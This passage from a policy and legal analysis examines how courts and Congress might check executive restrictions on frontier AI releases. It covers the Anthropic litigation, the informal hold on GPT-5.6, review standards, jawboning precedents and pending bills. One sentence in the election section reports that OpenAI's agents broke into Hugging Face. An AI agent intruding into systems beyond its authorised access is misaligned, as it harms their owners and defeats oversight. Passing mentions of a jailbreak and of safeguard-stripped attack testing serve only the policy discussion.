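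Neither ruling is final. The government was expected to appeal Lin's decision, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear its case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

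### One disputed test under three standards

Suppose a statute lets the Commerce Department restrict a model that would give an attacker substantial help in disabling a power grid. Government testers remove the safeguards from a model made by Larkfield, a fictional company, and get working attack code in 12 of 40 attempts. An outside laboratory leaves the safeguards on and succeeds in 2 of 200 attempts. Commerce orders the model offline, and Larkfield sues.

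| Standard | What the judge asks | Likely result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary or capricious | Did officials consider the important evidence and explain their choice? | Commerce wins if it explains why it removed the safeguards | It ignored the 200 attempts, or spared a rival with the same score |
| Substantial evidence | Could a reasonable person accept the evidence as enough? | Commerce wins | The code worked only on equipment that no power company uses |
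| Fresh review | Is the danger more likely real than not? | Either side could win | The judge's view of how soon users would get past the safeguards |

The first two standards are more alike than they sound. Both let officials choose between two sensible tests, and both rule out a finding made without evidence. Under either standard, Commerce could defend its choice of test by writing that users usually find a way around safeguards within weeks. The arbitrary-or-capricious standard may be more useful against favouritism, because it requires officials to explain why they treated similar companies differently.

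Under fresh review, Larkfield could win even if Commerce had acted reasonably. The judge would hear both sets of testers and might decide that the second test better reflected what customers can do. But a judge who knows little about computer security could get this wrong, though the court can appoint its own expert to reduce that risk. A hearing with experts also takes longer than reading a file.

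Judges may still defer to the executive when a statute sets a strict standard of review. The Freedom of Information Act requires fresh review when officials withhold records as classified, yet judges give substantial weight to the officials' sworn statements and seldom order disclosure. Congress could provide for lenient review in the first days of an order and require fresh review before the order can be extended for months.

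### Evidence the company cannot see

Judges can read classified evidence in private without showing it to the other side. They do this in lawsuits over the government's terrorist lists, where the listed group sees only the unclassified part of the record. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, which removes evidence from a case altogether and sometimes ends the case.

Private review works poorly for a technical dispute because a judge reading alone might not notice that testers had used an outdated version of a model or counted a harmless program as an attack. The developer's engineers would probably notice at once. A statute could let a few of the developer's lawyers and engineers with security clearances see the evidence under a court order, while everyone else got a summary. It could also require officials to hand over the questions and answers from their tests of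 the developer's own model, unless a question itself revealed a secret. Officials would sometimes have to retire a test question after using it in court.

The need for secrecy may also be smaller than officials suggest. In the California case, the government argued that its statute allowed it to limit disclosure. But Lin found no evidence that sensitive information had stopped the government from giving Anthropic notice, and the government had filed the entire record on the public docket.

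### Whether relief comes in time

A developer cannot wait long for a ruling, because newer models may overtake the disputed one within months. The D.C. Circuit expedited Anthropic's case and still took 200 days from petition to decision. Lin took 171 days to reach a final ruling, but she protected Anthropic's business by granting a preliminary injunction after 17 days.

To get a court order before the case is decided, a company must normally show that it will probably win and that it will otherwise suffer harm that a later ruling cannot repair. Lost sales can count as such harm, because the company cannot recover them from the government afterwards. The judge also weighs the harm the order would do to the government and the public.

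That was not enough in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to pause the designation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the court acknowledged Anthropic would likely suffer "some irreparable harm". The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war. Pausing an order against a consumer chatbot would not interfere with military operations in that way, but the government would still say that lives were at stake.

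Early relief is easier to justify for a model on the developer's servers, because a judge could reverse the order if new evidence appeared. The judge could also restore access for existing customers while keeping a disputed feature switched off. Published weights cannot be taken back, so developers of open models will have the most trouble getting early relief, and a short deadline for the final decision matters most to them.

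### When officials do nothing

Courts are much less willing to make officials act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners awaiting execution asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from carrying out lethal injections with drugs it had not approved for that use. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts presumptively cannot review a decision not to enforce a law. An agency has limited staff and must choose its cases, much as a prosecutor does. The Court left room for review where a statute gives officials guidelines for enforcement, or where an agency adopts a policy so extreme that it abandons its duties.

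If the Secretary of Commerce declined to restrict a dangerous model made by a favoured company, a lawsuit over that choice would probably fail under *Chaney*. Changing "may" to "shall" in the statute might not help much. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), two states argued that federal law required officials to arrest more immigrants, but the Court held that they had no standing to sue.

Courts can enforce deadlines more easily. Under the APA, a court can compel a specific action that the law requires, such as issuing a regulation by a fixed date. It can order officials to make a decision but usually cannot dictate the outcome. If Commerce missed the FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline for its rules, a developer or auditor with a real stake in them could ask a judge to set a schedule. An auditor whose application for an IVO licence sat unanswered could sue over unreasonable delay. But nobody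 could force the Under Secretary to write the regulations for state attorneys general, because the bill makes them optional.

The proposed duty to answer an auditor's warning within 72 hours would be easier to enforce than a duty to issue an order, because a judge can tell whether officials sent an answer. But finding a plaintiff would be difficult. Someone who fears an AI disaster generally lacks standing, and Congress cannot fix that just by allowing anyone to sue. It could let the auditor that sent the warning sue, although a court might doubt that the lack of an answer had injured the auditor.

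Congress can also bypass reluctant officials by letting others sue the developer directly. If state attorneys general can collect penalties from developers themselves, they do not need to prove that federal officials neglected their duty. People injured by a model have standing to claim damages, but their lawsuits come after the harm. Congress could let researchers sue for a safety report that a company failed to publish, since the Supreme Court has accepted that people can be injured when they don't get information a law entitles them to.

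Congress could also let whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty, as people who expose fraud against the government already can. The Justice Department can take over such a case or ask the judge to dismiss it, so an administration could still protect a favoured company, though it would have to do so in court. Three justices have questioned whether these lawsuits are constitutional, because the President does not choose the person who brings them.

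## Whether informal pressure would escape the statute

In June 2026 officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and the company agreed. OpenAI never received an order, which a court could have reviewed. A statute that regulates only orders would leave officials free to make such requests again.

### How officials held back GPT-5.6

The request came from two parts of the White House, Cairncross's cyber office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Altman also spoke with Lutnick on Wednesday, June 24. Axios' source said Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model, while Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's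 Mythos* says Lutnick warned Altman not to release it without their approval. Lutnick's department had forced a rival's best models offline 12 days earlier, so Altman would have had trouble treating either version as mere advice.

The next day Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. The preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI sent officials a list of names and received feedback on it. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reported that OpenAI's executives could not give details of how the White House was choosing.

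OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says the company was limiting the launch at the government's request because this was "the strongest path to broader availability". OpenAI evidently expected that refusing would delay broader release longer, although no law required it to wait. The post also says that the model had not crossed OpenAI's own threshold for critical cyber risk, but that uncertainty about its abilities justified a phased release. OpenAI may therefore have wanted some caution even without the request. But it had not originally planned to restrict access, according to a Politico report cited in PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*.

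CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given its "green light", and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during talks with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He did not say what the changes were, so outsiders can't tell whether officials obtained better safeguards or something unrelated to safety.

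A White House official denied that there had been any approval, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases rest with the companies. The official was right about the law, but the index of records in the Protect Democracy lawsuit shows that officials were clearing individual partners from June 25.

### Why a developer rarely refuses

The government is a customer, a licensing authority and an investigator, so an official can put pressure on a company by asking for a favour, without mentioning any of these roles. The Center for American Progress points out that OpenAI signed its contract for classified military systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic over its contract terms. BIS can send another export letter or delay a licence for chips bound for a developer's data centre abroad. Since the *Slaughter* ruling, the President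 can also dismiss a Federal Trade Commission member for declining to investigate a company the President dislikes.

Anthropic's planned share sale gives officials another form of leverage. The company had confidentially filed for the sale by June, according to the newspaper Dawn, and in practice a company needs the Securities and Exchange Commission to clear its documents before it can sell shares to the public. There is no public evidence that anyone has used this leverage against Anthropic, but its executives would have to consider the possibility before refusing a request.

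Industry representatives told Politico they were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). An adviser who works with the major labs said they seemed to be "walking on eggshells".

Fear does not explain all of OpenAI's cooperation. Axios' source said the company had been working with officials on the release since before the June letter to Anthropic. The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* suggests another motive, since people will find it harder to blame a company for a model the government helped to release. Whatever OpenAI's motives, a statute has to make refusal a realistic choice for the next developer, who may receive a worse request.

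A company that cooperates with the government can still be subject to a later order. A person close to Anthropic told Dawn that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government before release and received approval to deploy it. If so, the approval lasted three days. The reported jailbreak could have been a good reason for officials to change their minds, but nothing required them to explain why.

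### When a request becomes coercion

The Supreme Court has long held that officials cannot use threats to achieve censorship they could not order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people. The commission could not punish anyone, but in its notices it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and mentioned that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers visited distributors to ask what they had done. After one distributor stopped selling the listed books, the publishers sued, and the Court ruled for them, observing that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats".

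In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who supervised New York's insurers, had offered to overlook unrelated violations by Lloyd's of London if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed. It held that officials may try to persuade, but may not try to punish or suppress speech with what a listener would reasonably understand as a threat of government action. An appeals court later ruled that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

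In both cases the company under pressure gave in and someone else sued. The same thing happened after the US Attorney General demanded in October 2025 that Apple remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting immigration enforcement activity. Apple complied, and EFF, a digital rights group, now represents the app's creator against the government. A company that gives in has usually decided that good relations with the government are worth more than what it gave up, so it has little reason to pay for a lawsuit that would damage those relations.

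*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard it can be for outsiders to sue over informal pressure. Two states and five social media users complained that the Biden administration had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court held, six to three, that they lacked standing. The platforms had begun removing such posts under their own policies before much of the pressure, so the plaintiffs could not show that officials had caused the removals or would probably cause more.

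A customer shut out of GPT-5.6 would have had better evidence of causation, because OpenAI announced that the government had asked for the limit. But the restriction ended after 13 days, and a court would have wanted proof that officials were likely to exclude the same customer again. The customer would also have had to show that officials meant to suppress speech, when the reason they cited was the model's hacking ability. *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* would have applied directly if officials had demanded different answers about the President. They may not apply at all to a delay on security grounds, so Congress needs a rule against coerced delays that does not depend on the First Amendment.

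### What Congress should leave alone

Some informal contact is useful. A government tester who finds a dangerous flaw should be able to call the developer the same day. According to Smillie, Altman described the talks over GPT-5.6 as a "collaborative back and forth" and told CNBC that government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick". He expected the next review to go more smoothly. Altman had good reason to be polite about officials who would review his next model, but 13 days is faster than most procedures Congress could write.

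In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) favours relying on such cooperation instead of new law. OpenAI and Anthropic have let the government test models before release since 2024, and he supports a proposal for labs to share models with materially new abilities a few weeks early. He opposes mandatory review because officials who can block a company's revenue can extract concessions from it. He wrote that in May, before the June letter. The GPT-5.6 episode suggests that officials can gain the same leverage without mandatory review, as long as companies believe that refusing will lead to an order.

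The Cybersecurity Act of 2015 generally stops the government from using threat information that companies share voluntarily as a basis for enforcement against their lawful activities. The House draft of June would have extended that law to 2035, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. A similar rule for model testing would let a developer hand over a weak test result without giving officials grounds for an unrelated penalty. Officials would still need to be able to use the result in an emergency order; otherwise, a developer could block such an order by volunteering the evidence first.

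### Protections a frightened company would not use

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the House, appears to cover requests, because its exclusive-means clause applies to any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model. Lutnick's call arguably had that effect. But the clause covers only actions based on an imminent catastrophic risk, and officials justified the request by comparing GPT-5.6 with Mythos. The remedy is also poorly suited to requests, because the bill makes a forbidden action unenforceable, which a request already is, and only the developer can sue.

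Extending the "effect" test to every kind of risk would create a different problem, because a tester's report of a flaw would count as restricting the model if the developer delayed its launch for a week to fix it. Congress could exempt test results and technical advice, and forbid officials who ask for a delay to suggest that refusing will have consequences. Even then, a developer that wanted to stay on good terms with the White House would not enforce the rule.

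Protection from retaliation has the same weakness, but it would help a company that was already willing to fight. When Anthropic lost in the D.C. Circuit, the court treated the Pentagon's action as a response to a refused contract term, and on that view the First Amendment may not protect a company that simply says no. A statute should therefore protect the refusal itself. If an agency cancelled a contract or opened an investigation within six months of a refusal, the government would have to prove that it would have done so anyway. Some companies would then refuse a reasonable request to gain a defence against a penalty they deserved.

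Cruz and the Oregon Democrat Ron Wyden introduced the *JAWBONE Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in June. It would let an AI company file a complaint "without retaliation" with leaders of two congressional committees and the inspector general, or internal watchdog, of the official's agency. Both offices that made the GPT-5.6 request are in the Executive Office of the President, which has no inspector general.

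### Rules that could work without the company

The June House draft would have ordered a study of how the government pressures AI companies over content and expression. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* calls the subject a major conservative priority. The study would not have needed any company's consent, but Commerce Secretary Lutnick would have conducted it, so he would have been investigating calls like his own. The Cato Institute objected that researchers and Congress had already studied the problem at length, and proposed requiring officials to disclose their communications instead. The FRONTIER Act does not include the study.

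The JAWBONE Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would require agencies to send records of their communications with AI companies about expression to a central portal at least every 120 days. A public website would summarize the records. On that schedule, a request made on June 24 might not have reached the portal until late October. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, which helped make the GPT-5.6 request, would run the portal. The bill excludes classified material and permits redactions under the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions, which officials have already used to withhold the August framework. The chairs and senior minority members of two committees would see the unredacted records, but perhaps only once a year.

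A duty written for model releases could be faster and harder to evade:

> An official who asks a developer to delay or restrict a frontier model shall put the request and the reasons in writing within 24 hours. Within three days, the official and the developer shall each send a copy to the committees named in section 8(i) of the FRONTIER Act. The developer shall publish the request after 30 days, without details that would help an attacker.

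The law would require the developer to disclose the request, so the developer would not have to choose between complaining and staying quiet. Congress could compare the two copies, and if state attorneys general could enforce the developer's duty, a friendly Justice Department could not waive it. Two people who both wanted secrecy could still keep a phone call off the record, but a restricted launch is hard to hide, and committee members could ask why no request was on file. The GPT-5.6 request would have become public by late July, about two weeks after the full release. A President might claim executive privilege, but that privilege mainly protects advice he receives, and a request to a company is not advice to him.

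The 24-hour rule would make some officials hesitate to call about a real danger. Exempting reports of flaws would reduce that hesitation, although an official could then present a request as a report.

Congress could also separate the people who test models from those who buy them. Contracting officers could read a final test report, since the Pentagon needs to know whether a product is safe, but would be barred from discussing release dates with the developer. Testers would be barred from seeing pending contracts. CAISI should also be separate from BIS, because both now answer to Lutnick. These rules would bind officials whether or not a company objects. They would stop a mid-level purchaser from offering a developer a contract in exchange for delaying a release, but would not prevent the White House from instructing both testers and buyers.

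When a company will not sue over government pressure, lawsuits by users and competitors are the best answer. *Wyden, Cruz Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights*, from Sen. Ron Wyden's office, quotes him as saying that ordinary Americans "can't count on those companies to stand up" to officials. His bill would let any "person aggrieved" by coercion sue, and state attorneys general could sue for residents. If the government asked a judge to dismiss the case, plaintiffs could first request up to 30 days of access to evidence, which the judge could extend once by up to 30 more. This access would help plaintiffs get the kind of proof that was missing in *Murthy*.

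They could also claim damages, which matters when a restriction is short. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights* criticizes judges for dismissing cases when officials leave office, but a claim for past losses survives both the official's departure and the end of the restriction. A security firm that lost a customer during those 13 days because its rival was on the approved list could still sue in August.

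But the JAWBONE Act might not cover that firm. It forbids coercion aimed at a "content action", such as removing information or limiting a content provider's interaction with an AI system. A court might decide that delaying a whole model for security reasons is not a content action. Congress could add "delaying or restricting the release of an AI model" to the definition. The firm would still have to prove an explicit or implied threat, and officials who had only asked for help would have a defence. Even with that defence, some officials would stop asking for help, including a few who had found a real danger.

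## Whether Congress could enact such a law

The President could veto a bill that would stop the President's own officials from pressuring developers in private. Overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Congress has overridden only about 7% of vetoes in which the President sent the bill back.

Members of the President's party often support a bill until he vetoes it. In January 2026 the House failed to override Trump's veto of a Colorado water pipeline bill that both chambers had passed without recorded opposition. Few of the Republicans who voted to sustain that veto would vote to override his veto of a bill limiting his own powers.

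A President who doesn't want to endorse a bill can let it become law by leaving it unsigned for ten days, not counting Sundays. But if Congress adjourns during those days, the unsigned bill can fail without a chance of an override. An AI bill that reaches the President just before Christmas faces that risk.

### The annual defence bill

Congress has passed a defence authorization bill every year since 1961, and members attach unrelated measures to it because Presidents are reluctant to veto it. The December 8 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has one division on water projects and another on forest management.

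Defence bills have limited Trump before. The one Congress passed in December 2020 capped the construction money a President could redirect in a national emergency, as Trump had done for his border wall. He vetoed it, partly because of the cap, and Congress overrode him by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. It was the only override of his first term and came after he had lost the election.

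In December 2025, President Trump signed a defence bill that repealed war authorizations (Washington Examiner, *NDAA text neglects IVF expansion and housing but includes China restrictions*, 2025). His administration had used one of them, from 2002, in its legal case for killing an Iranian general in 2020. He got a lot in return, as the bill wrote 30 of the administration's own proposals into law, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Conference Text Legislative Summary*. However, he lost much less by giving up an old authorization for a finished war than he would by giving up a power his officials had used six months earlier.

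This year's defense bill limits executive discretion over AI, but only over hardware. It includes the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts, and on December 8 Congress was on track to pass them within days with bipartisan support, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had added the AI Overwatch Act to the Senate's version in July. As first introduced in the House, the act would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before licensing sales of advanced chips to China, and Congress could then block a sale by joint resolution. The act's supporters fear that Commerce will allow too much, and no coalition of that size has yet formed over the concern that Commerce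 will forbid too much.

A few leaders settle the final text of a defence bill in private talks, so a small number of opponents can keep a provision out. In 2025 opponents kept out a bar on state AI laws that Trump and senior Republicans wanted, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. This year senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, September 2026). Private drafting also gives outsiders little time to find mistakes, so the FRONTIER Act's reference to a subsection that doesn't exist could easily survive in a 3,000-page bill.

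### Limits that start late or end early

Congress could make Trump more likely to sign a limit by delaying it until the next presidential term begins on January 20, 2029. He would lose no power, and neither party knows who will be President by then, so each has a reason to fear a President from the other party. The constitutional amendment that limits Presidents to two terms similarly exempted Harry Truman, who was in office when Congress proposed it.

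The drawback of waiting until 2029 is that current practice would govern every model released in 2027 and 2028. Section 8's emergency power and its exclusive-means clause should also take effect on the same day. If the emergency power began at once and the clause began in 2029, Trump would have a new power on top of his existing ones for two years.

Limits with an expiry date work the other way, binding the President who signs them and freeing a later one. According to PolicyRisk, the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would stop the Pentagon from cutting American forces in Europe below 76,000 for more than 45 days until it makes certain certifications, and that limit would end on December 31, 2028. In a frontier AI law, the power should expire, not the limits on it. A White House that offers to accept "a sunset" may mean that the limits would expire, and Congress would then need the President's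 signature to renew them.

### The trade over state laws

The White House wants federal law to preempt, or override, state law, and it needs Congress to do that. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. In March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress bar states from regulating AI development, calling it "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. Under the proposal, states could still enforce general laws against fraud, protect children and consumers, control where data centres go, and decide how their own police and schools use AI, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

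The June House draft drew a similar line, but only for three years. Roll Call reported that it would have barred state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. An ordinary fraud law doesn't regulate AI specifically, so it would have survived. But the wording went well beyond catastrophic risk and could have covered California's law requiring developers to summarize their training data. Section 9 of July's FRONTIER Act is narrower because it targets frontier safety laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. However, the bill has no expiry date, so states would permanently lose the smaller set of powers it covers.

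State officials of both parties have fought broader versions. In 2025, 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a tax bill. One of their main arguments was that Congress had offered nothing to replace the protections it would cancel. The June 2026 draft included a replacement, but labour unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In a commentary for LawAI, Bullock expected resistance from Republicans too.

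The sponsors reply that uniform standards would spare developers a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance, and the trade group CCIA has also argued for a single set of rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing the same core, so the rules do not yet vary much. Industry has a stronger argument about the future, since 20 more states may write their own definitions of an incident.

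Safety advocates also worry about what companies would do with a federal bill. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it arguably makes blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Any law that limits officials is open to that complaint, and the complaint is fair unless the law also leaves them an emergency power they can actually use. Supporters of section 8 will have to persuade safety groups that it does.

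The trade is also lopsided, which its critics have mostly missed. A company can raise preemption in court as soon as a state sues, without any help from the administration. But the FRONTIER Act's duty to hire an IVO depends on the administration licensing one, so an administration could sign the bill, let the state laws fall and never license an IVO. Congress could give the White House a reason to carry out the law by keeping each state law in force until the federal duty that replaces it has begun.

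Two House plans published on November 19 avoid most of the problem by letting stronger state laws survive. They are Trahan's revised summary of the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act outline from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy said it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". The outline includes a "targeted emergency authority" and promises due process. But both plans give up overriding stronger state laws, the best thing Congress has to offer Trump, so enacting either would probably require offering him something else or having a different President.

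| Proposal | Effect on state frontier AI laws | When preemption ends | Stage by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March | Bars state regulation of AI development | Not reported | Recommendation to Congress |
| House draft, June | Bars laws specifically regulating development | After three years | Gave way to the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Largely displaces them | Never | No House vote; sponsors revising it |
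| FRONTIER Act, November summary | Keeps stronger ones | Does not apply to those laws | Full text not public in late November |
| SAFE AI Act, November outline | Keeps stronger ones | Does not apply to those laws | No bill text yet |
| Senate draft | Overrides state AI laws | Not reported | No text published by mid-September |

### What the election changed

By its own standards, Congress came close to acting in the autumn. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about their own products, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their testing bill. In a letter obtained by Solender (2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), they wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating their own bill. Cruz had cancelled a committee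 session to amend and vote on legislation before the August recess so that he could work on child safety, and in September he said only that he might hold one, according to Stan.

The House made less progress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17. Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation", and the House left for six weeks. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". Two weeks later he signed the accord with AI companies, but he has not publicly supported any limit on his own officials.

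Democrats then won both chambers in November. They could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, according to a letter to the party's leadership candidates posted by the Office of Sen. Hickenlooper (2026). Even with 56, they would need four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most Senate bills require, and 11 to override a veto. Bills not passed by January 3, including H.R. 9925 and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, will expire with the old Congress, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

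John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wants the Senate to consider a select committee on AI, a temporary panel with its own staff. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had called for a bipartisan one in September (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*), and Lieu privately suggested one for the House. Chris Van Hollen, who ran against Chuck Schumer for Senate majority leader, prefers a joint committee of both chambers (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). A select committee could build the expertise that Congress lacks, but such committees often cannot send a bill to the floor, so the Commerce Committee would still have to agree.

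Democrats have focused mostly on regulating companies. Hickenlooper asked for outside evaluations, clear rules for developers and perhaps a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. He did not mention the June letter or limits on the President. Van Hollen wants independent evaluations, liability for developers and stronger export controls, which could expand the powers of the bureau that sent the letter. A Democratic Congress may therefore regulate frontier AI without restraining the executive. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the election to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks it could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

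Congress looks unlikely to enact a law limiting Trump's discretion over frontier models before 2029 unless the law also gives him something he badly wants. The best chance is probably next year's defence bill, in which Democratic chairs could offer preemption of state frontier laws in exchange for section 8 or a narrower definition of "export". Another alarming letter from Commerce would improve the odds, because it would give the companies a reason to lobby for the limit.

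### Oversight without a new law

Congress has gone furthest with hearings. In July, Kessler answered some of the House committee's questions about the June letter, but the members had no easy way to make him answer the rest. Starting in January, Democratic chairs will choose the witnesses and can issue subpoenas, which the minority cannot do alone.

No subpoena over the June letter or the August framework has become public. Subpoenas to officials can take years to enforce, because the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute anyone for contempt. The House subpoenaed Trump's former White House counsel, Don McGahn, in April 2019 and questioned him in June 2021.

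A committee might do better to subpoena the companies. OpenAI has the emails in which officials cleared its customers, and Anthropic has its correspondence about Fable 5. A company that would never volunteer these records could hand them over under subpoena and tell the White House it had no choice. The executive might sue to stop the company from complying, as the Justice Department did in 1976 after a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for the government's wiretap requests. The appeals court declined to rule for either branch and told them to negotiate, so subpoenaing the companies may also end in a compromise over who can read which records.

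The House Foreign Affairs Committee has a quicker option. Meeks can already demand the information Commerce collected about Fable 5, and from January his party will have the votes on the committee to publish it.

Congress could also use a funding rider, a condition in a spending bill, to restrict informal release approvals. No such rider for frontier models has become public. The President could veto the spending bill, but he also needs the money it provides. Appropriators could fund the extra staff Kessler wants on the condition that the bureau publish its reasons for restricting a model. A carelessly drafted rider could also stop CAISI from testing models.

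Senators have apparently not used holds on nominees either. A senator places a hold by refusing to let a nomination proceed quickly, usually to extract an answer from the administration. Republicans weakened the tactic in 2025 by letting the Senate confirm many lower-ranking nominees in a single vote. Democrats will have more leverage in January, when they will hold the majority and can refuse to schedule a vote at all. They could demand the framework's seven pages in exchange for confirming the next head of BIS, though Trump could leave an acting official in charge for months. The Senate would not have this leverage over the FRONTIER Act's own regulator, because the new Under Secretary would not need a Senate vote.
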